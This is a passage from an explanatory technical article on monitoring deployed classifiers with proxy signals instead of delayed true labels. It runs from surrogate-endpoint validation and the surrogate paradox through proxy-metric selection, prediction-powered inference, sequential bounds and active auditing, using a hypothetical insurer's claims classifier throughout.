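| New policy terms | 8,000 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 15% | 10% |
| B gets worse | 8,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 10% | 15% |

An alarm set at 12% disagreement would miss the new policy terms and go off when only B got worse. Training more versions on the old claims would not help with the new terms, because every version would learn the old rule.

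A worst-case critic does not help either. Since the forms have not changed, no critic can disagree with the model more on the new forms than on the old ones, except by chance. Dis² would give an upper bound of 10 + 0 + 3.4 = 13.4%, but the true error rate is 15%. With 100,000 claims from each period, the bound would fall to 11.1%. D3M would raise an alarm only at its false-alarm rate.

Models can also make the same mistakes when the correct labels have not changed. In CelebA, separately trained models can all learn to associate blond hair with women, so their agreement on blond men is no evidence that they are right. A critic has an advantage here because it is trained to find a different rule that also fits the old data. If blond men rose from 1% of photographs to 30%, a critic that disagreed with the classifier on all of them would have a Δ of 29 points.

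The error predictor can learn to predict this mistake directly if the labelled data include some blond men. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on CelebA by increasing the share of blond men in the incoming photographs. Although the predictor explained only 35% of the variation in errors, the threshold monitor raised an alarm almost as quickly as the same test run on true errors. A monitor that tracked the average predicted error raised its alarm much later.

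Language models raise a similar problem, because a model that has learned a misleading association may repeat the same wrong answer each time. Agreement among several answers sampled from one model is therefore weaker evidence that they are correct than agreement with a source that does not share the model's training data. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of such associations and examined whether they undermine detectors of false statements. The detectors used the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers or probes of its internal activations.

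## How is a proxy chosen and validated?

Medical researchers had to validate proxies long before machine learning. A drug trial that counts deaths or strokes can take years, so researchers often judge the drug by something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure, which they call a surrogate endpoint. Their validation methods compare treated with untreated patients, but the main condition for a valid surrogate also applies to monitoring.

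### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed calling a measurement a surrogate only if a test of the treatment's effect on it is also a valid test of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint. Researchers usually check four conditions, which *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression* applies to multiple sclerosis:

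1. The treatment improves the true endpoint.
2. The treatment improves the surrogate.
3. The surrogate and the true endpoint are correlated.
4. After adjusting for the surrogate, the treatment has no significant remaining effect on the true endpoint.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. If A is the treatment group, S the surrogate and Y the true endpoint, the idea behind it is

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

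One standard for validating a surrogate requires that two patients with the same surrogate value have the same prospects, whether or not they took the drug. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls this standard very high and probably unrealistic. Finding no significant effect of the drug after accounting for the surrogate does not prove that the standard is met, because a small trial may miss an effect that exists.

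The condition can fail even if the drug works entirely through the surrogate. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (Chen, 2026) gives an example that can be applied to a patient's general health. Suppose the surrogate equals the patient's health, plus 1 point if the patient takes the drug, and the outcome equals the surrogate plus health. An untreated patient with a surrogate value of 5 has a health of 5 and an outcome of 5 + 5 = 10. A treated patient with the same surrogate value has a health of 4 and an outcome of 5 + 4 = 9.

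For monitoring, A becomes the period and Y becomes whether the model's answer is wrong. A proxy then transports if, among cases with the same proxy value, the model is as likely to be wrong now as it was in the reference window. The insurer's confidence scores did not transport when the policy terms changed, because the model's accuracy on claims with 90% confidence fell from 90% to 85%.

### The surrogate paradox

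Even when a surrogate and an outcome are correlated, a treatment may not move them in the same direction. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, irregular heartbeats associated with cardiac death. The drug reduced arrhythmias and won approval, but later trials found that it increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome, even though better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes.

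The table shows how this can happen, using invented numbers.

| Group | Patients with arrhythmia | Deaths among them | Deaths among the others | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 40% | 10% | 2% | 5.2% |
| Drug | 10% | 15% | 7% | 7.8% |

Patients with arrhythmia die more often in both groups, and the drug prevents three quarters of arrhythmias. But its side effect adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of death. A rule fitted to untreated patients would predict that the death rate would fall to 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%.

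The same thing could happen to the insurer if it released a new version of its classifier along with a screen that gives a persuasive explanation for each answer. Handlers might then overrule 5% of answers instead of 6%, even though the error rate had risen from 10% to 13%. They would still overrule wrong answers more often than right ones, so the proxy would still correlate with errors across individual claims.

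*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Better surrogate values must be associated with better outcomes, the treatment must shift the surrogate towards better values, and treated patients must do at least as well as untreated patients with the same surrogate value. The arrhythmia drug fails the last condition, since 7% of treated patients without arrhythmia die, compared with 2% of untreated ones. Checking that condition requires outcomes for treated patients, which the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers therefore look at how well a surrogate predicted the effects of earlier treatments.

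### Choosing a proxy from many past experiments

*A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that studies combining several trials distinguish individual-level association from trial-level surrogacy. The first means that patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and the second means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. For the insurer, the corresponding questions are whether the model is wrong more often on low-confidence claims, and whether accuracy falls in weeks when average confidence falls. Average confidence must meet the second condition to serve as a proxy for the weekly error rate.

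Technology companies can study the trial-level relation because they run hundreds of A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version of a product. The target is often a slow or noisy measure, such as how many users remain active. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect and the true effect on the target:

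quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / signal variance)

Here r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the target. The signal variance measures how much the true effect on the proxy varies between experiments, and the noise variance measures the chance error within one experiment.

The best proxy depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose proxy A has r = 0.9 but its noise variance is 8 times its signal variance, while proxy B has r = 0.5 and a ratio of 0.56. Their qualities are 0.30 and 0.40, so B is better. In an experiment with ten times as many users, the noise variance is a tenth as large, so the qualities become 0.67 and 0.49, and A is better.

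Past experiments can also make a proxy look better than it is. The proxy and the target are measured on the same users, so chance differences between the groups affect both. Tripuraneni and colleagues simulate experiments in which the true effects have a correlation of only 0.2, but the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance of the true effects. The raw correlation would be about 0.53. Their method estimates the noise within each experiment and removes its contribution.

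The method then combines several proxies into a composite, with weights that maximise its quality. Two proxies that mostly repeat each other do not both get a large weight. In an evaluation on 307 A/B tests from a recommendation system, with whole experiments held out, the composite had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier way of choosing weights and 0.258 for the best single proxy.

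*Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) treats sensitivity and agreement with the target as separate goals. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which a metric changes significantly. Across 70 metrics and more than 300 experiments, the more sensitive metrics tended to correlate less with the long-term target. The target's short-term value had the highest correlation and the lowest sensitivity.

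A composite is Pareto optimal if no other weights would improve either sensitivity or correlation without reducing the other. Zito and colleagues compute a set of such composites and leave the final choice to the product team. They tested the chosen proxy on more than 500 experiments from the following six months and found it 8.5 times as sensitive as the short-term target. The proxy changed significantly in 72% of the experiments where the long-term target did, compared with about 40% for the short-term target. It never moved significantly in the wrong direction in these experiments, but it did in fewer than 1% of cases in other analyses. The long-term target was measured in the last week of a 30-day experiment, so the results do not show whether the proxy predicts effects beyond a month.

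If an experiment measures both the proxy and the target, the two results can be combined in a weighted average. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) derives the weights from past experiments and applies them at Netflix. The target gets more weight in larger experiments because its measurement is less noisy.

### What carries over to monitoring

An operator can apply the same proxy-quality formula to past periods instead of experiments. Sites with few cases may need a steadier proxy, even if it follows the error rate less closely. If the insurer measures overrides and errors on the same 200 claims each week, an unusually hard sample raises both, and this shared noise makes them correlate even if the classifier's true error rate never changes. Measuring them on separate samples avoids this.

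Monitoring lacks the random assignment of an A/B test. The two groups in an A/B test experience the same holidays and price changes, so the effects mostly cancel out when the experimenter compares the groups. A monitor compares this week with an earlier period, so anything that happened in between can move the proxy. The insurer could use the experimental methods directly only if it randomly divided its claims between two versions of the classifier.

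Sensitivity also needs a different definition for monitoring. Zito and colleagues count every significant change in a metric towards its sensitivity, but a change in the metric when accuracy stays the same is a false alarm.

Both Google studies also assume that future experiments resemble past ones. That is plausible for small changes to a recommendation algorithm, but less so for a new kind of fraud. Google also has hundreds of experiments, while an insurer with three years of labels has about 150 weeks of data, which may include only a few distinct shifts.

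### Validation on whole shifts

Operators rarely test monitors under real conditions. Naveed and colleagues found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production. Their review lists the reliability of proxies relative to true labels as an open problem.

An operator with old labels can adapt the experimenters' approach as follows:

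1. Collect past periods or sites with complete labels, and set the tolerance before looking at the results.
2. Group the data by shift, so that all the weeks affected by one change stay together. Use the labels to mark each shift as harmful or benign.
3. Hold out one whole shift. Fit the proxy's rule and choose its alarm threshold on the rest.
4. Replay the held-out shift week by week, giving the monitor only the data and labels that it would have had at the time.
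5. Repeat this for every shift, and report the error of the estimates, the missed harmful shifts, the false alarms and the delay.

Holding out random cases instead can hide a complete failure. Suppose the insurer's model was 90% accurate before the new policy terms and 85% accurate after them, and the insurer pools equal numbers of claims from the two periods. A rule fitted to a random half of the pool estimates 87.5% accuracy, which is correct for the other half, so its error appears to be zero. If the insurer holds out all the claims from after the change, the rule estimates 90% and is wrong by 5 points. The insurer will be in this second situation at the next shift, when it won't yet have labels for the new claims.

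The next table shows a hypothetical report for the insurer. A shift counts as harmful if accuracy falls below 88%, and the monitor raises an alarm if its estimate of accuracy falls below the same threshold.

| Held-out shift | True accuracy | Estimate | Harmful | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More handwritten claims | 85% | 86% | Yes | After 2 weeks |
| New policy terms | 85% | 90% | Yes | None |
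| Missing claim amounts | 82% | 84% | Yes | After 1 week |
| More claims filed by app | 90% | 87.5% | No | False alarm |
| Fewer invalid claims | 92.5% | 91% | No | None |
| Holiday season | 89.5% | 90.5% | No | None |

The estimates are off by 2.2 points on average, which is more than the tolerance. The average error would be only 0.8 points if overestimates and underestimates canceled out. The monitor misses one of three harmful shifts and raises a false alarm in one of three benign ones. When it detects harm, it takes one or two weeks, while labels take at least 60 days.

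The benign shifts are necessary because a monitor that raised an alarm every week would detect all the harmful ones. The insurer should also compare the estimates with the simplest alternative, assuming that accuracy is still 90%. That assumption would be off by 3.5 points on average, so the proxy is an improvement.

Six shifts are too few to judge the monitor reliably. Even if it had caught all three harmful shifts, it might miss most others, because a monitor that misses 63% of harmful shifts still has a 5% chance of catching three in a row. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29 harmful shifts. Operators can add shifts from other sites or simulate them on old data, but they should report simulated shifts separately, because these include only the failures that somebody thought of. An operator who tries ten proxies on the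 same shifts should also hold back the most recent shifts for a final test, because the best-scoring proxy may have been lucky.

### Seven estimators compared

Chen's simulations show how quickly estimates from a surrogate can fail when Prentice's fourth condition does not quite hold. They model online experiments in which early signals, such as website visits, are available for every customer, but the final outcome is known for only some. The insurer is in a similar position while it waits for labels.

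The table compares the seven estimators in experiments with 10,000 customers, 20% of whom have known outcomes. The precision gain, measured when the surrogate is valid, is the typical error from using known outcomes alone divided by the estimator's error. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contain the true effect, so it should be about 95%. The last two columns show coverage when 20% or 40% of the treatment's effect bypasses the surrogate.

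| Estimator | Method | Precision gain | Coverage, 20% bypass | Coverage, 40% bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled-only | Compares known outcomes | 1.0 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Naive surrogate | Multiplies the effect on the surrogate by a fitted slope | 2.6 | 81.9% | 5.7% |
| Surrogate index | Predicts everyone's outcome and compares the predictions | 2.9 | 68.2% | 2.1% |
| Composite proxy | Weights surrogate effects using past experiments | 3.2 | 66.4% | 0.9% |
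| PPI++ | Corrects the predictions with known outcomes | 1.4 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| AIPW | Corrects them using each outcome's chance of being known | 1.4 | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Hybrid | Averages the surrogate index and PPI++ | 2.0–2.2 | 93.4% | – |

PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, uses a small labelled sample to correct a model's predictions. The surrogate index has no such correction. It assumes that customers with the same early signals have the same average outcome in both groups, so it misses almost exactly the part of the effect that bypasses those signals.

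The table above includes the first two of Chen's eleven designs, the valid surrogate and the partial bypass. The next table gives coverage for seven more designs, the last of which has two versions, with 5% to 20% of outcomes known.

| Design | Surrogate index | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts the outcome in only one customer group | 40.6% | 94.4% |
| Index fitted before the relation to the outcome changed | 30.9% | 95.2% |
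| Few known outcomes | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| Three surrogates | 95.2% | About 95% |
| Curved relation | 93.4% | About 95% |
| Surrogate rises but lowers the outcome, while the treatment helps directly | 0% | About 95% |
| Outcomes known for the earliest customers, customer mix drifts | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| Outcomes known for the earliest customers, treatment effect drifts | 0% | 56.8% |

The index fitted on 50,000 past cases is the closest to a monitoring proxy. After it was fitted, the slope between surrogate and outcome rose from 0.5 to 0.7. PPI++ used current outcomes, so part of its advantage came from fresher data rather than the correction.

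The last row shows that estimates can be far off when labels are delayed. The known outcomes came from the earliest customers, and the treatment's effect grew afterwards. All four methods tested there, including labelled-only and AIPW, underestimated the average effect by about a third or more.

In the tenth design, which combined a curved relation with a 40% bypass, the surrogate index was about 40% too low and PPI++ was unbiased. In the remaining design, which measured decisions instead of coverage, a company ran 200 small experiments and launched every change with a significant positive effect. Compared with using only labelled data, the surrogate index cut the losses from wrong decisions by 52% and PPI++ cut them by 12%. But when the surrogate pointed in the wrong direction in 10% of experiments, the index led to about 3.2 harmful launches per portfolio instead of 0.23. PPI++ led to fewer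 than 0.5 in both cases.

### Failures that are too small to detect

A test can miss errors in the surrogate index, so an operator who waits for a failed test may keep using an unreliable index. Chen examined a test that compares the index with PPI++ and flags a problem if they differ by more than chance would explain. With 10,000 customers, when between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the surrogates, the index's coverage fell below 90%, but the test detected the bypass less than half the time.

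The test is less precise than the index, so it can miss a bias large enough to matter. With a 20% bypass, the index is too low by 0.037, about 1.5 times its standard error of 0.025, which reduces the coverage of its confidence interval to 68%. The test compares the index with the PPI++ estimate, which depends on the few known outcomes, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.045. The bias is only 0.8 times this, and the test detected it in about 14% of simulations.

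More data did not remove the problem. With 100,000 customers, the test could detect smaller violations, but the index's intervals also narrowed, so smaller violations could make them unreliable. The harmful violations that went undetected now ranged from 3% to 16% of the effect. Using the index whenever the test found no violation still gave only 70% coverage with a 20% bypass.

Chen found the same gap in real data from Hillstrom, an experiment in which 64,000 customers received either a marketing email or none. The surrogate was a website visit and the outcome was a purchase. The emails increased visits from 10.6% to 16.7% of customers, and the share of visitors who bought something from 5.4% to 6.4%. The surrogate index applies one purchase rate, about 6.2%, to all visitors. Multiplying that rate by the 6.1-point rise in visits gives an estimated effect of about 0.37 percentage points,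 but purchases actually rose by 0.50 points.

Chen hid 80% of the outcomes at random, 500 times, and measured how well each method recovered the effect in the full data. The surrogate index had 24.9% bias and 7.2% coverage, and the test flagged a problem in only 11% of the splits. PPI++ had 97.2% coverage, but its estimates were only 3% more precise than those from the known outcomes alone. The hybrid still had 10.7% bias.

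On Criteo, an advertising dataset with 14 million users, the index was 49% too low and the test detected this every time. But in samples of 300,000 users, the test detected the problem only 22% of the time, even though the index's intervals never contained the true value. The coverage of PPI++ fell to 85% in samples of 30,000 users, because the labelled part of the untreated group included only a few purchases.

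Chen recommends choosing in advance to use PPI++ as the main analysis if the known outcomes are a random sample and include enough purchases or other events in each group. A warning from the test is then a reason to distrust the index, but the index may be unreliable even if the test gives no warning.

The insurer would face the same gap if it checked its proxy against a small audit. Suppose average confidence is 90% and true accuracy is 88%. With 10,000 claims, the range around the confidence estimate extends about 0.6 points either side, so it would almost never include the true accuracy. But a weekly audit of 200 random claims has a standard error of more than 2 points, so it would differ significantly from the proxy in only about one week in six. Detecting the 2-point error in four weeks out of five would require about 1,900 labels a week.

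## How can a small number of fresh labels correct a proxy?

An audit too small to show whether a proxy is biased can still correct the bias. The operator subtracts the proxy's average on the audited cases from the average of their true labels, then adds the difference to the proxy's average over all cases. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this method for estimates that rely on machine-learning predictions. For a simple average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" that survey statisticians already used.

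### Adding the average gap

Let e be 1 if the classifier's answer to a case is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let z be 1 if the proxy flags the answer as wrong and 0 if it does not. If the operator has N current cases and audits n of them at random, then

corrected error rate = (average of z over all N cases) + (average of e − z over the n audited cases)

Suppose the insurer counts every override by a claims handler as a flag. This week, handlers overruled 6% of the classifier's 10,000 answers. Investigators then checked a random 200 of the claims straight away, with these results:

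| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier wrong | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Classifier right | 2 | 180 | 182 |
| Total | 11 | 189 | 200 |

In the audit, the classifier was wrong on 9% of claims and handlers had flagged 5.5%, so the average gap is 3.5 points. The corrected error rate is 6 + 3.5 = 9.5%.

The estimate is unbiased even though handlers missed half of the errors. Because the audit is random, the average of z has the same expected value in the audit as among all cases. It therefore cancels out:

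E[z] + (E[e] − E[z]) = E[e]

A poor proxy makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, and this would be true even if handlers overruled answers at random. The correction also works if the proxy has changed, for example because an LLM judge was updated, as long as the same version scored all of this week's cases.

The 95% range around the estimate is approximately

± 1.96 · √(Var(e − z)/n + Var(z)/N)

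Here Var(e − z) is 0.0538 and Var(z) is 0.0564, so the corrected estimate is 9.5%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The audit labels alone would give 9%, plus or minus 4.0 points. Without the overrides as a proxy, the insurer would need about 300 labels instead of 200 to get a range as narrow as the corrected one.

That is still too imprecise for a tolerance of 2 points, because the error rate could be anywhere from 6.3% to 12.7%. The insurer would need about 550 audit labels with the overrides, or 790 without them, to narrow the range to 2 points either side.

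### How much weight to give the proxy

Correcting a useless proxy in this way gives a worse estimate than ignoring it. If handlers had overruled 6% of answers at random, Var(e − z) would be about 0.138 and the range would widen to 5.2 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the proxy a weight λ:

estimate = (average of e in the audit) + λ · (average of z over all cases − average of z in the audit)

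With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the labels. With λ = 1, it is the same as the formula above. Any fixed weight leaves it unbiased, and the weight that minimises its variance is

λ = Cov(e, z) / [(1 + n/N) · Var(z)]

For the insurer, the covariance is 0.040 and the best weight is about 0.7. The estimate becomes 9.3%, and the 200 labels with the proxy now give the same precision as about 316 labels alone, up from 298. Tuning matters more when the proxy is poor, because the weight then falls towards zero. In large samples, the tuned estimate is never less precise than the labels alone.

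The possible gain depends on R², the squared correlation between the proxy and the labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that the share of labels saved is about R², so a proxy that explains half of the variation in the labels halves the number needed. In the insurer's audit, R² is 0.38, so about 126 labels with the overrides would give as precise an estimate as 200 without them.

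Adding more unlabelled cases helps less and less. According to *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026), when predictions have an R² of 0.60, 1,000 survey responses are worth 2,174 responses with predictions for 10,000 people, and 2,463 with predictions for 100,000. Unlimited predictions could not raise this above 2,500. With overrides as the only proxy, the insurer's 200 labels could never be worth more than about 320.

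Arawjo (2026) uses simulations to derive similar rules for LLM judges in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. The correction is worthwhile if the squared correlation between judge and human scores is at least 0.4, and a judge below 0.2 is too poor to use. The insurer's overrides fall just short of the 0.4 threshold.

A proxy that correlates highly with human labels still needs correction. Arawjo found that statistical tests on raw judge scores produce too many false positives, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when the judge and humans agree almost perfectly. In one demonstration, a test on scores from a judge in "substantial agreement" with human raters showed a highly significant difference where none existed.

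The same approach works for measures other than the error rate. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (Zou, Witten and Williamson, 2026) extends it to the true positive rate (recall), the false positive rate and the AUROC. The insurer could use it to estimate what share of invalid claims the classifier catches.

### When the correction fails

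The cancellation works only if the audited cases are a random sample of current ones. Zou and colleagues call this condition "missing completely at random", meaning that whether a case has a label depends on neither its inputs nor the label itself. Suppose the insurer saved money by using the first 200 files that investigators closed. These would mostly be simple claims, perhaps with 8 errors and 7 overrides. The estimate would then be 6 + 0.5 = 6.5%, compared with 9.5% from the random audit.

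If the audited cases differ from the rest only in their distribution of inputs, so that P(Y|X) is the same in both groups, the operator can reweight them using estimators that Zou and colleagues derive. Reweighting could correct for too few handwritten claims in the audit, but not for investigators closing a file faster when the classifier was right.

A random sample of all claims may also include too few claims from a small group to estimate that group's error rate precisely. If one claim in ten is handwritten, an audit of 200 includes only about 20 handwritten claims. With an error rate of 28%, the labels alone would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

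The proxy must not be trained on the audit labels. An error predictor trained on the same 200 claims would fit them unusually well, so the measured gap would be too small and vary too little. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that this makes confidence intervals too narrow. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), fitting the predictor on those labels reduced the coverage of 95% intervals to 87.1%.

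Cross-fitting, which splits the labels into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted on the others, restored coverage to 94.0%. Its intervals were about a third wider than the faulty ones but half as wide as those from the labels alone.

Rare errors cause a different problem. If the true error rate were 1%, a random audit of 200 claims would have a 13% chance of containing no errors. If handlers had also overruled none of the audited answers, every gap would be zero and the formula would treat the proxy as perfect. Chen's intervals for advertising data were similarly too narrow because the labelled sample contained few purchases. The formulas are also unreliable with very few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* reports clear departures from simulated results below 20 labels, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15.

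Finally, late labels correct the estimate for a past week. If the insurer waits for files to close normally, its newest complete sample consists of claims decided 60 days ago. Adding the gap from that sample to this week's override rate assumes that the gap has not changed, so the estimate may be biased. If the policy terms had changed since then without handlers noticing, the estimate would stay at 9.5% while the true error rate was about 5 points higher. The insurer can shorten the delay by paying investigators to check a random 200 claims early.

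### Checking again and again

Each weekly test is another chance of a false alarm, even if the operator adds the new labels to the old ones. An ordinary 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong when it is checked once, at a sample size chosen in advance. If the operator keeps checking indefinitely, random fluctuations will eventually cross the bound even if the model has not changed.

Podkopaev and Ramdas demonstrated this on simulated data with a constant mean. They set the allowed chance of error at 10%. An ordinary bound's error rate stayed within that limit when they checked it once, but quickly exceeded it when they checked continuously.

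Dividing the 10% false-alarm allowance among all the checks prevents the excess false alarms but makes real changes harder to detect. This correction does not account for successive averages sharing most of their data. When Podkopaev and Ramdas halved the allowance at each check, the bound did not tighten as more data arrived.

They instead use bounds that hold at all times simultaneously. One kind works like a series of bets. Suppose the insurer wants an alarm when the error rate passes 12%, and starts with an imaginary capital of 1. For each audited claim, it multiplies the capital by 1.22 if the classifier was wrong and by 0.97 if it was right. At an error rate of exactly 12%, the average multiplier is

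0.12 × 1.22 + 0.88 × 0.97 = 1

The bets are then fair, and at lower error rates they lose money on average. The probability that the capital ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the insurer checks. If it reaches 20, the insurer raises an alarm. With a true error rate of 15%, the alarm would typically take about 760 labels, or nearly four weeks at 200 audited claims a week. With an error rate of 20%, it would take about 190 labels.

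The betting bounds assume a constant error rate. For data that keep drifting, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound the running risk, which is the average risk since monitoring began. Uncertainty about the reference window also delays the alarm by raising its threshold, by about 2.5 points in their simulation with 1,000 reference labels.

In a test on images of handwritten digits, the monitor had a tolerance of 10 points and received distorted images in batches of 50. Images with the digit shifted off-centre consistently triggered an alarm, but blurred images and images with a zigzag line did not. The shift is arguably the mildest of the three distortions to a human eye, but it reduced the network's accuracy the most.

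### Adding unlabelled cases to the monitor

Prediction-powered risk monitoring combines these bounds with the correction from audit labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to supply a provisional label for each case. At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. It calculates the deployed model's average loss on the unlabelled cases, using the provisional labels.
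2. It corrects this average with the cases that also have true labels.
3. It updates the running risk and its lower bound.
4. It raises an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the reference risk plus the tolerance.

The monitor can tune the weight on the provisional labels, but only with data from earlier steps. A weight tuned on the current labels would depend on the same chance errors it is meant to reduce, which could bias the estimate. With this restriction, the limit on false alarms holds no matter how poor the second model is.

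Zhang and colleagues gave the monitor one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones per step, and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. In the first test, they gradually added noise to an image classifier's inputs, and a larger network supplied the provisional labels. In the second, a small language model answered questions that became harder from step 200. The steps in the table are approximate.

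| Test | Running risk crosses the limit | Alarm with labels alone | Alarm with unlabelled cases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 600 | 800 | 760 |
| Language model | 280 | 530 | 500 |

The unlabelled cases shortened the delay after the crossing modestly, from 200 steps to 160 in the image test and from 250 to 220 in the language-model test, even though they gave the monitor 16 times as many cases. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm during the image test.

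Using a better second model to supply the provisional labels brought the alarm forward more than tuning the weight did. In the language-model test, the average alarm came at step 509 with the smallest model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Tuning the weight instead of fixing it at 1 brought the alarm forward by 11 to 21 steps, depending on the model.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the limited gain to the corrected estimate's wider range. The loss on one labelled case lies between 0 and 1, but with full weight on the provisional labels, the corrected estimate can lie between −1 and 2. The bound has to allow for these more extreme values, so the monitor raises an alarm earlier only if the provisional labels reduce the variance enough to compensate.

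A stricter limit on false alarms would lengthen the delay. Zhang and colleagues allotted 20 percentage points of the 25% limit to errors in the bound on the current risk. In their approximate formula for a model that is already harmful when monitoring begins, the delay is proportional to ln(1/δ), where δ is this allotment. Reducing δ from 20% to 5% would make the delay about 1.9 times as long if everything else stayed the same.

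*Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another way to reach the same goal. An auxiliary model predicts the deployed model's errors, and occasional labels keep a range around those predictions reliable. On a dataset of forest types, this monitor detected excessive risk much sooner than one that used only the labels.

### Auditing doubtful cases more often

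The audits so far gave every case the same chance of selection. An operator can learn more from the same number of labels by auditing cases more often where the proxy is likely to be wrong. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, select case i with a known probability πᵢ and divide its gap by that probability:

estimate = (1/N) · [sum of zᵢ over all cases + sum of (eᵢ − zᵢ)/πᵢ over the audited cases]

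Here z can also be a probability of error, such as 30% for an answer with a stated confidence of 70%. If every case has the same probability n/N of being selected, the formula matches the original correction, apart from small differences in how many cases happen to be selected.

The division by πᵢ is essential. In the insurer's reference week, the classifier was wrong on 30% of the 2,000 claims it classified with 70% confidence and on 5% of the other 8,000. Suppose the insurer audits 100 claims from each group and finds 30 errors in the first and 5 in the second. The simple average is 17.5%, but the true error rate is 10%. Dividing by πᵢ counts each audited claim in the first group as 20 claims and each one in the second as 80, which gives (30 × 20 + 5 × 80)/10,000 = 10%.

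The best selection probability is proportional to the typical size of the gap between e and z. For the reference week, the insurer would audit about 3.6% of claims with 70% confidence, 2.4% of those with 90%, and 1.1% of those with 98%. This would make 200 labels worth about 250 labels from a uniform audit. Zrnic and Candès report much larger savings, over 80% of the labels in some experiments, but they compare their method with estimates that use no predictions.

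The advantage can disappear when the model becomes confidently wrong. After the new policy terms take effect, 300 of the 500 newly wrong answers have a confidence of 98%, where the insurer now audits least. Each one the insurer finds counts for about 90 claims, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of them happen to be sampled. The estimate would still be unbiased, but 200 labels chosen with the old selection probabilities would make it only about as precise as 190 labels from a uniform audit.

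Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, observed a similar loss in election survey data. They trained a model on a small dataset, so its uncertainty scores were poor, and then used it to choose which people to ask about a presidential candidate. This gave noisier estimates than choosing people at random. Their remedy is to mix the two sets of probabilities:

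π = (1 − ρ) · π_active + ρ · π_uniform

The method estimates the best value of ρ while allowing for errors in the uncertainty scores. In the survey data, the mixture was more precise than either method alone, and all three achieved the intended 90% coverage. An operator who expects the data to shift has good reason to choose a high ρ, because confidence scores may become unreliable under shift, when the audit matters most.

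Operators can also update the selection probabilities after each label. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose the next case from all those not yet labelled and retrain the predictor as labels arrive. On eight datasets, their method usually gave more precise estimates than an earlier method that went through the cases in a fixed order. But in some settings, the extra adaptation made the estimates less precise than those from simpler methods.

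The method of Wu and colleagues gives every unlabelled case at least a minimum chance of selection. Without this minimum, the operator might never audit some groups, and errors in those groups could not affect the estimate. The operator must also record each case's selection probability before drawing the sample. Claims that customers complain about or that a manager picks by hand have no known selection probability, so the insurer can use them to find faults but should leave them out of the corrected error rate.

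## When should a proxy be recalibrated, and how?

An operator who audits a random sample every week can correct the proxy using that week's labels, as in prediction-powered inference, and does not need a correction rule from an earlier period. An operator with fewer labels has to reuse an earlier rule, and should recalibrate it when its estimates become more biased than is acceptable for the decision, though detecting that bias also requires current labels.

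### Testing an old rule on new labels

Let g(z) be the probability that the old rule gives for the classifier's answer being wrong on a claim with proxy value z. For an audited claim, the residual is e − g(z), where e is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Over all of this week's claims, the true error rate equals the average of g(z) plus the average residual, so the rule is unbiased this week exactly when that average residual is zero.

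Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, use this as a transport test. The operator applies the old rule to n randomly chosen current cases with trusted labels and calculates

t = (average residual) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the residuals. A value beyond about 2 in either direction is evidence that the rule no longer transports. The test asks for less than Prentice's fourth condition, because errors at different values of the proxy may cancel out.

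After the insurer's policy terms changed, the model's average confidence still implied an error rate of 10%, but the true rate was 15%. An audit of 200 claims would detect this average residual of 5 points only about half the time.

The number of labels needed to detect a bias b with 80% power is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / b²

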